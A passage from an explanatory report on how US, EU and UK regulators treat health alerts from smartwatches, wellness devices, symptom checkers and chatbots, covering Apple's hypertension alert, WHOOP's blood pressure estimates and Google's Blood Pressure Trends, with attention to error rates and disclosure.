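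The plan lets Apple retrain the model and "modify logic for surfacing a notification", which seems broad enough to include the threshold. It does not let the software keep learning on users' watches, so Apple has to lock each new version before release. In one type of test, participants wear one watch for daily data collection. In another, for changes to the watch itself, they wear one on each wrist for 30 days and swap them on day 15.

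Each new version must be non-inferior to the first release, meaning it can't be worse by more than a set margin. This should limit how far Apple can move the threshold. If the requirement applies to sensitivity and specificity separately, a much lower threshold would fail on specificity and a much higher one on sensitivity. Comparing every version with the first release, rather than the previous one, also prevents small losses from adding up. But Apple's summary doesn't give the margin, so outsiders can't tell how large a change the plan allows.

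The same requirement could make it harder for Apple to adopt a better threshold. Suppose new evidence showed that people would benefit from a threshold that produced twice as many correct alerts, even with several times as many false alarms. A version with that threshold would probably fail the comparison, and Apple would have to apply again.

When Apple uses the plan, it must update its instructions and describe how the new version performs. Wearers could therefore learn of a change in error rates if they reread the instructions after an update.

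### What the review does not require

Neither decision required evidence that alerts make people healthier. The FDA assumed that finding AF or high blood pressure is useful and examined how well the software detects them. That assumption is more likely to hold for high blood pressure than for AF found by a watch.

The FDA's review doesn't require a maker to publish how many false alarms it would accept to find one more case. Apple may have justified its performance goals to the FDA in these terms, but doctors and wearers can't examine that justification. The earlier estimate, that Apple's threshold implies a false alarm is slightly worse than a missed case, might be wrong, and Apple could correct it by publishing its reasoning.

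Apple is also not required to publish error rates after launch. In its letter, the FDA reminds Apple to report adverse events, but such reporting works best when a device visibly injures someone or breaks down. A person whose watch misses their high blood pressure usually has no reason to report anything. Apple could measure these errors by sending blood pressure cuffs to a random sample of wearers. If nearly all of 1,000 wearers who had received no alert took readings for a week, Apple could estimate the share with high blood pressure to within about three percentage points.

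The FDA can be slow to publish its rules. The law gives the agency 30 days to announce a De Novo classification in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, but it published the rhythm rule there in February 2022, more than three years after the decision. Blankenship (2026) reports in *FDA Sets New Rules for AI Software That Flags Possible Heart Conditions* that the order for the class that includes the blood pressure alert took effect on 11 September 2026. The classification had applied since August 2023.

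### Is the light standard justified?

The best argument for a light standard is that these alerts only suggest a further test. A cuff reading or an ECG can correct a false alarm before anyone starts treatment. Ordinary blood pressure cuffs also reach the market on evidence of accuracy, without a trial showing that their owners live longer.

Outcome trials would be slow as well. LOOP followed people for more than five years, long enough for a watch maker to replace both its sensor and its algorithm. A company that had to run such a trial for each version might stop improving its product, or avoid the rules by selling it as a wellness feature. The FDA argues that De Novo classification gives patients better access to "beneficial innovation", partly because companies that later make similar devices can use the cheaper route.

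Critics can reply that a low risk per alert can add up to substantial harm when tens of millions of people wear the product. The further test doesn't help people who skip a check because they got no alert. The 510(k) route may also lower standards over time, because each new product can become the predicate for the next. The blood pressure alert has lower sensitivity and specificity than Viz HCM, and a future maker could now use that alert as its predicate.

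A good accuracy study seems enough for the blood pressure alert but not for the AF alert. The FDA could have authorised the AF alert on condition that Apple run a trial after launch, which would have given people access while Apple gathered the evidence.

The secrecy is harder to defend than the lack of trials. Publishing the performance goals, the curve showing performance across possible thresholds, and the reasons for the chosen threshold would take Apple little effort and cause no delay. Competitors might learn something from the curve, but they can already buy the watch and test it.

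### Draft rules for measuring blood pressure without a cuff

The FDA is more specific about devices that display a blood pressure reading. On 23 January 2026 it issued draft guidance, *Cuffless Non-invasive Blood Pressure Measuring Devices* (2026), which recommends an average error of no more than 5 mmHg in either direction and a standard deviation of the errors below 8 mmHg. A further limit allows less spread when the average error is larger.

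The draft describes three tests, and a device should pass each one that applies to it separately:

- A static test checks accuracy soon after set-up.
- A stability test checks whether accuracy lasts. If a maker says that a device stays accurate for 28 days after calibration with a cuff, it should test the device on day 1, around day 14 and on day 28.
- A change test checks whether the device can follow a real rise or fall, of at least 15 mmHg in the upper number or 10 in the lower one.

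The change test matters because a device could do well in the static test by repeating the cuff reading it received at set-up. At least 30% of the measurements in the change test should follow a large rise, and at least 30% should follow a large fall.

The draft recommends at least 85 people for a study of adults aged 21 to 50, and at least 85 more for each special group the device is meant for, such as people over 50, pregnant women or people with an irregular heartbeat. At least a quarter of participants should come from each of three bands of skin tone.

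Even a device that passed could misclassify many people near the threshold for high blood pressure. Suppose its errors averaged zero and had a standard deviation just under 8 mmHg. A person whose true upper number was 122 would get a reading of 130 or more about 16% of the time, and a person at 138 would get one below 130 just as often.

The draft does not cover Apple's alert, because the alert gives no reading and belongs to a different class. A maker whose sensor is too inaccurate to display a number can therefore still seek clearance for an alert, for which the FDA has published no numerical minimum. This leaves the product with the weaker signal under a less explicit standard, which may be sensible, since a rough signal can be enough to justify suggesting a proper measurement.

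The FDA still listed the guidance as a draft in March 2026, and even a final version would not be binding. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the agency's priorities for the following 12 months include final guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life and a first draft of guidance on generative AI. The device guidance could affect how makers update alerts, and the generative AI guidance could affect health chatbots.

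### The European Union and the United Kingdom

Rule 11 of the European Union's Medical Device Regulation sets the class of most medical software. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is normally in class IIa. It is in class IIb if a decision based on it could cause serious deterioration in someone's health, and in class III if the decision could cause death or irreversible harm. A blood pressure alert most likely belongs in class IIa, while an alert for a lost pulse is more likely to belong in a higher class.

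From class IIa upwards, an independent organisation called a notified body must assess the product before it can carry the CE mark. The maker must show that the remaining risks are acceptable when weighed against the benefits, which seems closer to comparing H and B than the American rules are. However, Rule 11 only determines how closely the notified body examines the product, not how many false alarms are acceptable for each case found.

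European law gives the public less information than the FDA does about the evidence behind the original decision on most alerts, but it requires more regular follow-up. Makers must publish a summary of safety and clinical performance only for implants and class III devices. For class IIa software, they must update a safety report at least every two years, but it goes to the notified body, not to wearers.

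Decisions under the European and US systems can also differ in outcome and timing. Google's loss-of-pulse alert was available in several European countries in 2024, before the FDA cleared it in 2025. Its breathing alert went on sale in Europe in 2026 without an FDA evaluation. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed moving some medical software into lower risk classes, which could reduce the checks on future alerts.

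In the United Kingdom, Northern Ireland follows the EU regulation, while Great Britain has its own rules from 2002, which are based on older European law that let makers certify more software themselves. Great Britain also accepts the CE mark, and transitional rules made in 2023 allow this until June 2030 for devices that meet the current EU regulation. A watch maker can therefore often use its European assessment to sell the same alert in Great Britain. Since June 2025, makers selling there have also had stricter duties to monitor their products and report serious incidents, but these duties don't include publishing how often an alert is wrong.

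## Which health alerts reach the public without a regulator's test?

In the United States, a health warning can reach the public without review if the maker sells the product for general wellness, keeps the warning vague and uses low-risk technology. Since January 2026, these products can include watches that estimate blood pressure. Their makers don't have to publish how often the warnings are wrong. Google launched Blood Pressure Trends in September 2026 and sells it as a wellness feature. Symptom checkers and chatbots mostly go unreviewed for other reasons. European law also exempts wellness software, but generally treats symptom checkers as medical devices.

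### The general wellness policy

Wellness products can reach the public without FDA review in two ways. In 2016 Congress changed the legal definition of a medical device to exclude software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease. For other low-risk wellness products, the FDA chooses not to enforce its rules. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* (2026) puts all wellness hardware in this second group, along with software that links healthy habits to a particular disease. The FDA could start enforcing its rules on this group by rewriting its guidance, but only Congress could bring the excluded software back under them.

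The FDA's current policy, *General Wellness* (2026), replaced a 2019 version on 6 January. It lets makers sell a low-risk product without clearance if they intend it only for general wellness. They also don't have to follow the device rules on manufacturing or report injuries to the agency. A product isn't low risk if it pierces the skin, is implanted or uses a technology, such as a laser, that could hurt someone without specific safeguards.

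This definition of risk mostly covers physical harm from the product itself, but a wrong health warning causes harm through how the person responds to it. The FDA acknowledges that a workout tracker may be inaccurate but still considers it low risk because the manufacturer makes no claims about disease.

The 2026 revision mainly concerns sensors. The FDA now accepts that a product using light to estimate blood pressure, blood oxygen or blood glucose can be a wellness product, as long as the maker does not intend it to diagnose disease, replace a cleared device or prompt specific medical action. If the product shows values like those doctors use, the maker must validate them, but the FDA sets no limit on the error and accepts the maker's own testing as an example of validation. The draft guidance on cuffless medical devices, issued the same month, does recommend error limits.

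### What an exempt warning may contain

A wellness product may tell users that seeing a health professional "may be helpful" when a result falls outside the range appropriate for wellness use. The FDA attaches four conditions to such notifications:

- They name no disease or medical condition.
- They don't call the result abnormal, pathological or diagnostic.
- They contain no clinical threshold, diagnosis or treatment recommendation.
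- They don't provide ongoing alerts or monitoring intended to manage a disease.

A message that meets these conditions might read, "Your readings this month were outside your usual range. You may find it helpful to talk to a health professional." The wearer wouldn't know whether to borrow a blood pressure cuff, take an ECG or get more sleep. A message saying that about 7 in 10 people who get the alert have high blood pressure would be far more useful, but it wouldn't qualify for the exemption because it names a condition. A vague warning may also do more harm when it is wrong, because a doctor has more possible causes to rule out.

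Vagueness also makes errors harder to count. If an alert names no condition, it is unclear which test would prove it wrong. Researchers could check for high blood pressure, for example, but the maker could reply that the feature was never meant to detect it.

The FDA warns that a product's inclusion under the policy "does not establish that it has been shown to be safe and/or effective". Without published error rates, buyers can't judge for themselves how reliable a warning is. Suppose two unreviewed watches show the same warning message and each catch 41% of people with undiagnosed high blood pressure, but one has a specificity of 92% and the other 80%. In a group where 29% of people have the condition, a warning from the first watch would be right about 68% of the time and one from the second about 46%.

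The boundary between wellness and medicine is also hard to follow. A wellness product normally can't refer to specific diseases, but *Refresh on General Wellness* (Roberts and Deoras, 2026), a presentation by two FDA officials, describes an exception for claims that healthy habits may reduce the risk of a disease. A maker can promote exercise as a way to help avoid high blood pressure but can't warn wearers that they may already have it.

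### WHOOP's blood pressure estimates

The FDA took a much stricter view in 2025, when WHOOP, a maker of fitness bands, began offering daily estimates of both blood pressure numbers. WHOOP argued that the feature was for wellness and therefore not a medical device. The FDA replied in its *Warning Letter* (2025), sent on 14 July, that a blood pressure estimate is "inherently associated" with diagnosing high or low blood pressure, regardless of disclaimers. The agency had evidence that people were using the feature to monitor their hypertension.

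The agency also wrote that "providing blood pressure estimation is not a low-risk function". A falsely low reading could reassure someone with hypertension. If a doctor then measured a high value, the earlier reading might lead them to put this more reliable measurement down to nerves at the clinic, known as white coat hypertension, and delay treatment.

The letter fit poorly with the government's enthusiasm for wearables. Weeks earlier, the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., had told a congressional committee that he would like all Americans to use them (Gonzalez, Petrikovsky and Newberger, *Blood Pressure Rising*, 2025). WHOOP refused to disable the feature, according to Bloomberg Law's *Whoop Refuses to Pull Blood Pressure Tool After FDA Warning* (2025).

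The January 2026 guidance then included an example that closely resembles WHOOP's product, a wrist-worn device that tracks activity and recovery and shows sleep, pulse and blood pressure. The FDA considers such a device low risk if the maker has validated the blood pressure values. On 17 June, the FDA told WHOOP in its *Closeout Letter* (2026) that it did not intend to enforce the device rules for the feature. It cited the new guidance and WHOOP's changes to the product and its labelling, and limited the decision to the modified version.

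The closeout letter doesn't describe WHOOP's changes, so outsiders can't tell how much those changes mattered compared with the new policy. The letter also gives no accuracy figures. SGB Online's *Whoop Gets a Win for BPI Feature* reports that WHOOP trained its model on over 32,000 sleep sessions from more than 11,000 members and validated the results against clinical readings, but the amount of training data doesn't show how large the errors are.

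The FDA has not fully explained why it changed its view of the risk. Its guidance still advises makers to consider whether the agency actively regulates products of the same type. In 2025 the FDA used that point against WHOOP because the agency regulates blood pressure monitors. It still regulates them, yet it now gives a blood pressure watch as an example of a low-risk product.

### Is the lighter rule a good idea?

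The arguments for the change are access, innovation and low risk. Makers that need no clearance can offer an alert sooner and at lower cost, prompting people with undiagnosed high blood pressure to check it. They can also improve their software without having to determine whether each change needs a new review. The sensor itself is harmless, and the next step can be a cuff reading, as with Apple's cleared alert. A lighter policy also leaves the FDA more time for riskier devices.

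These arguments are stronger for people who would otherwise never check their blood pressure than for people who already have a diagnosis and might skip their pills after a reassuring estimate. The FDA's evidence from 2025 suggests that disclaimers don't stop people from using a wellness feature to monitor a disease.

The policy may also disadvantage makers who publish their results. Apple obtained clearance and published a sensitivity of 41%, which critics used to work out how many people the watch would miss. A rival that publishes no figures avoids such criticism, even if its feature is worse. More broadly, devices outside medical regulation may face less scrutiny of safety, security and unequal performance between groups, according to a UK Parliament briefing that Boxall cites.

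One compromise would exempt makers from review if they collect and publish data. The FDA plans a related pilot called TEMPO. According to the Congressional Research Service, the agency will not enforce its rules for selected digital health devices in a Medicare programme while it gathers real-world data on risks and benefits. Requiring makers of wellness alerts to publish error rates within a year of launch would give the public the most important information without delaying the product.

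### Google's monthly trends

Google's new features show what buyers can and can't find out under the wellness policy. Weaver (2026) announced their launch for Pixel Watch users on 24 September in *Our new health and safety tools are live in the Google Health app*. Blood Pressure Trends and Insulin Resistance Trends each give a monthly summary. Insulin resistance is a poor response to insulin, the hormone that helps cells take in sugar, and it can lead to type 2 diabetes. Neither feature needs a blood test or a cuff. Mehta explains that Samsung's Galaxy Watch, by contrast, needs monthly calibration with a cuff but can estimate blood pressure on demand.

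It is unclear whether Blood Pressure Trends looks for high blood pressure or only for rising blood pressure. Thng, a Google director, says it helps people spot "persistent higher cardiovascular trends". 石井 (2026) writes in *Health ガーディアン「血管ストレスレベル」脈拍波形をAIが分析* that the Japanese version checks for a continuing rise over several weeks and reports it on the first of the month. A feature that detected only rises would miss someone whose blood pressure had been high and steady for ten years.

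Google's marketing and small print also give different impressions. In the small print, Google says the features are "not a prescreener" for hypertension or diabetes. Yet Google also says its tools can act as an early warning system for diabetes, according to Cooper (2026) in *Google's newest Pixel Watch feature can monitor your blood pressure*. Few buyers would see much difference between an early warning and a prescreening test. In Japan and Mexico, Google calls the two features "vascular stress" and "metabolic stress" trends, which makes it even less clear to wearers what a warning means.

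#### The published validation

*WavesFM* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the AI model on which Google built Blood Pressure Trends. One neural network learns from 15-second recordings of pulse and movement, and a second learns how these patterns change over a week. The researchers tested whether the model's output could predict 58 traits, including diseases and medications, in participants from a Fitbit hypertension study.

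Participants reported those traits in questionnaires, and for diseases they said whether a doctor had ever told them they had the condition. The test therefore shows how well the model identifies people who already know they have high blood pressure, but the feature is most useful for people who don't know they have it. Many people with a diagnosis also take drugs that change the pulse. The model identified users of calcium channel blockers, a common type of blood pressure drug, with a score of 0.80, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. So it might recognise some people with high blood pressure partly by their treatment.

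A score of this kind measures only how well a model ranks people. It doesn't depend on the alert threshold, so buyers can't use it to work out how many cases the feature misses or how many healthy people it alarms.

The model on the watch may also differ from the one in the paper. Cao and colleagues trained their model on about 400 million minutes of data from 324,000 people. Google has given larger figures for the product, more than a billion minutes from over 500,000 people, according to Android Authority's *Pixel Watch 5 could become your early warning system with Health Guardian* (2026).

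The same article says that Google tested the technology against 24-hour blood pressure monitors, which would be a much better test than a questionnaire. 9to5Google's *Fitbit Labs testing ‘Unusual Trend Detection’ and Hypertension Study* says that Google's hypertension study planned to send such monitors to some participants. Google therefore probably has the data to calculate how often the feature is wrong, but its launch announcement gives no error rates.

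| | Apple's blood pressure alert | Google's Blood Pressure Trends |
|---|---|---|
| US status | Cleared by the FDA | Sold as a wellness feature |
| What the wearer gets | An alert about possible hypertension, or nothing | A summary every month |
| Published test | Finished alert against 30 days of home cuff readings | Underlying model against self-reported diagnoses |
| Sensitivity and specificity at launch | 41.2% and 92.3% | Not in the launch announcement |

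In November, Google Research presented a system that reportedly detects 65.8% of hypertension cases, but that figure applies to the monthly summary only if the summary uses the same model and threshold.

Apple ran its study to support applications to regulators around the world, and the published results let people work out what the absence of an alert means. epocrates' *Smartwatch hypertension alerts show promise but miss many cases* (2026) gives a negative likelihood ratio of 0.64, so a wearer who gets no alert has odds of hypertension about a third lower than before. Someone who gets an unremarkable summary from Google can't make that calculation. A monthly summary with no bad news may also be more reassuring than getting no alert from Apple.

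Google supports the insulin resistance feature with a paper in *Nature* that tested accuracy against standard blood tests. Science News' *Smartwatch data can be used to assess early diabetes risk* reports that the researchers studied 1,165 people and combined watch data with routine laboratory results and traits such as age. The laboratory results and personal traits predicted insulin resistance better than the watch signals did. Accuracy measured with laboratory results is a poor guide to the accuracy of a feature that Google promotes as not needing "a single drop of blood".

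### Symptom checkers and chatbots in the United States

The wellness exemption doesn't suit chatbots that give medical warnings. A chatbot that says someone's headache could be meningitis and tells them to go to hospital has named a disease and recommended medical action. Chatbot companies mainly argue that they don't intend their products for diagnosis or treatment. A general chatbot also writes letters and code, which makes it easier to argue that it is not a medical device.

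The FDA can look beyond a disclaimer, as it did with WHOOP in 2025. It judges a product's intended use from the maker's statements, the product's design and how the company sells it. By that standard, a dedicated health service that reads medical records would be harder to defend than a general chatbot. But the agency's later retreat over WHOOP suggests it may not be eager to challenge such a service.

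In its guidance on software and mobile apps, the FDA says it does not intend to enforce the device rules for programs that use a checklist of symptoms to suggest possible conditions and advise when to see a doctor. This policy covers many symptom checkers, so their makers can sell them in the United States without showing the agency how many emergencies they miss.

#### Why software for clinicians gets different treatment

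On 6 January 2026 the FDA also revised its guidance on clinical decision support, software that helps health professionals choose tests or treatments. The new guidance is more lenient towards software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate. Under the 2016 law, clinical decision support is not a device if it meets several conditions, including that professionals can review the basis for its recommendations themselves. This exclusion doesn't cover software for patients.

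The legal distinction between doctors and patients makes sense in principle, because a doctor can check a recommendation against an examination and years of training. Most patients can't, and people in the Oxford chatbot trial had trouble picking out the relevant suggestions. Hurried doctors may also accept bad advice, but they can question it. In practice, patients get little of the extra protection the law seems to offer, because the FDA doesn't enforce its rules for many symptom checkers, and chatbot companies say their products are not for medical use.

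A wearable combined with a chatbot could give the specific warning that an exempt notification can't contain. Google offers a paid AI coach that explains the monthly trends. If a wearer asked why their blood pressure is "trending high", the coach might reply that they could have hypertension. The Congressional Research Service notes that the revised guidance doesn't specifically address AI products, and that developers and consumers can't always tell when AI analysis of wearable data falls under the wellness policy.

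In the British poll that Boxall cites, more than 60% of respondents searched online for answers about their wearable data, while 28% consulted a medical professional.

The FDA has sought advice on generative AI from its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts that can only advise the agency. In November 2024 the committee discussed medical devices that use the technology, and in November 2025 it discussed mental health devices. At the second meeting, questions arose about where a wellness product ends and a medical device begins.

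### Europe and the United Kingdom

In the European Union, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for purposes such as diagnosing, monitoring or predicting disease. The introduction to the EU's medical device regulation excludes software for lifestyle and well-being. Whether software counts as a device therefore depends heavily on the maker's stated purpose, as it does in the United States. In 2012 the EU's highest court ruled that a system for recording brain activity was not a medical device, because its maker did not intend it for medical use.

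Symptom checkers are regulated more strictly in the European Union than in the United States. One that suggests diagnoses or levels of care normally counts as a medical device, and under the current regulation it usually needs an outside assessment, though some older products can still use transitional rules. Great Britain also treats such checkers as devices, but its older rules let makers certify many of them themselves.

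A general chatbot is harder to classify because its maker can say it has no medical purpose. OpenAI left the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom out of the first release of ChatGPT Health in January 2026. Privacy law may have influenced that decision as much as medical device law.

### State laws and consumer protection

American states have begun to regulate health chatbots, mostly by limiting what the products can claim or do. In August 2025, Illinois banned companies from offering AI therapy without a licensed professional. Since January 2026, California has barred AI products from implying that their advice comes from a licensed health professional.

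Another California law requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to a crisis service. From July 2027, these companies must report how many referrals they made in the previous year. The counts won't show how many referrals were false alarms or how many people in danger received none. None of the three laws requires a company to publish how often its health advice is wrong.

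Consumer protection agencies can act against misleading health claims even when a product is not a medical device. In 2016 the Federal Trade Commission settled a case against the maker of Instant Blood Pressure, a phone app. The agency said the company's advertising had falsely claimed the app was as accurate as a blood pressure cuff. Researchers had found that it gave falsely reassuring readings to nearly four in five people with high blood pressure.

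That case depended on a specific claim that researchers could test. A consumer agency would struggle to disprove a notification that contains only the weak claim that a health professional "may be helpful."
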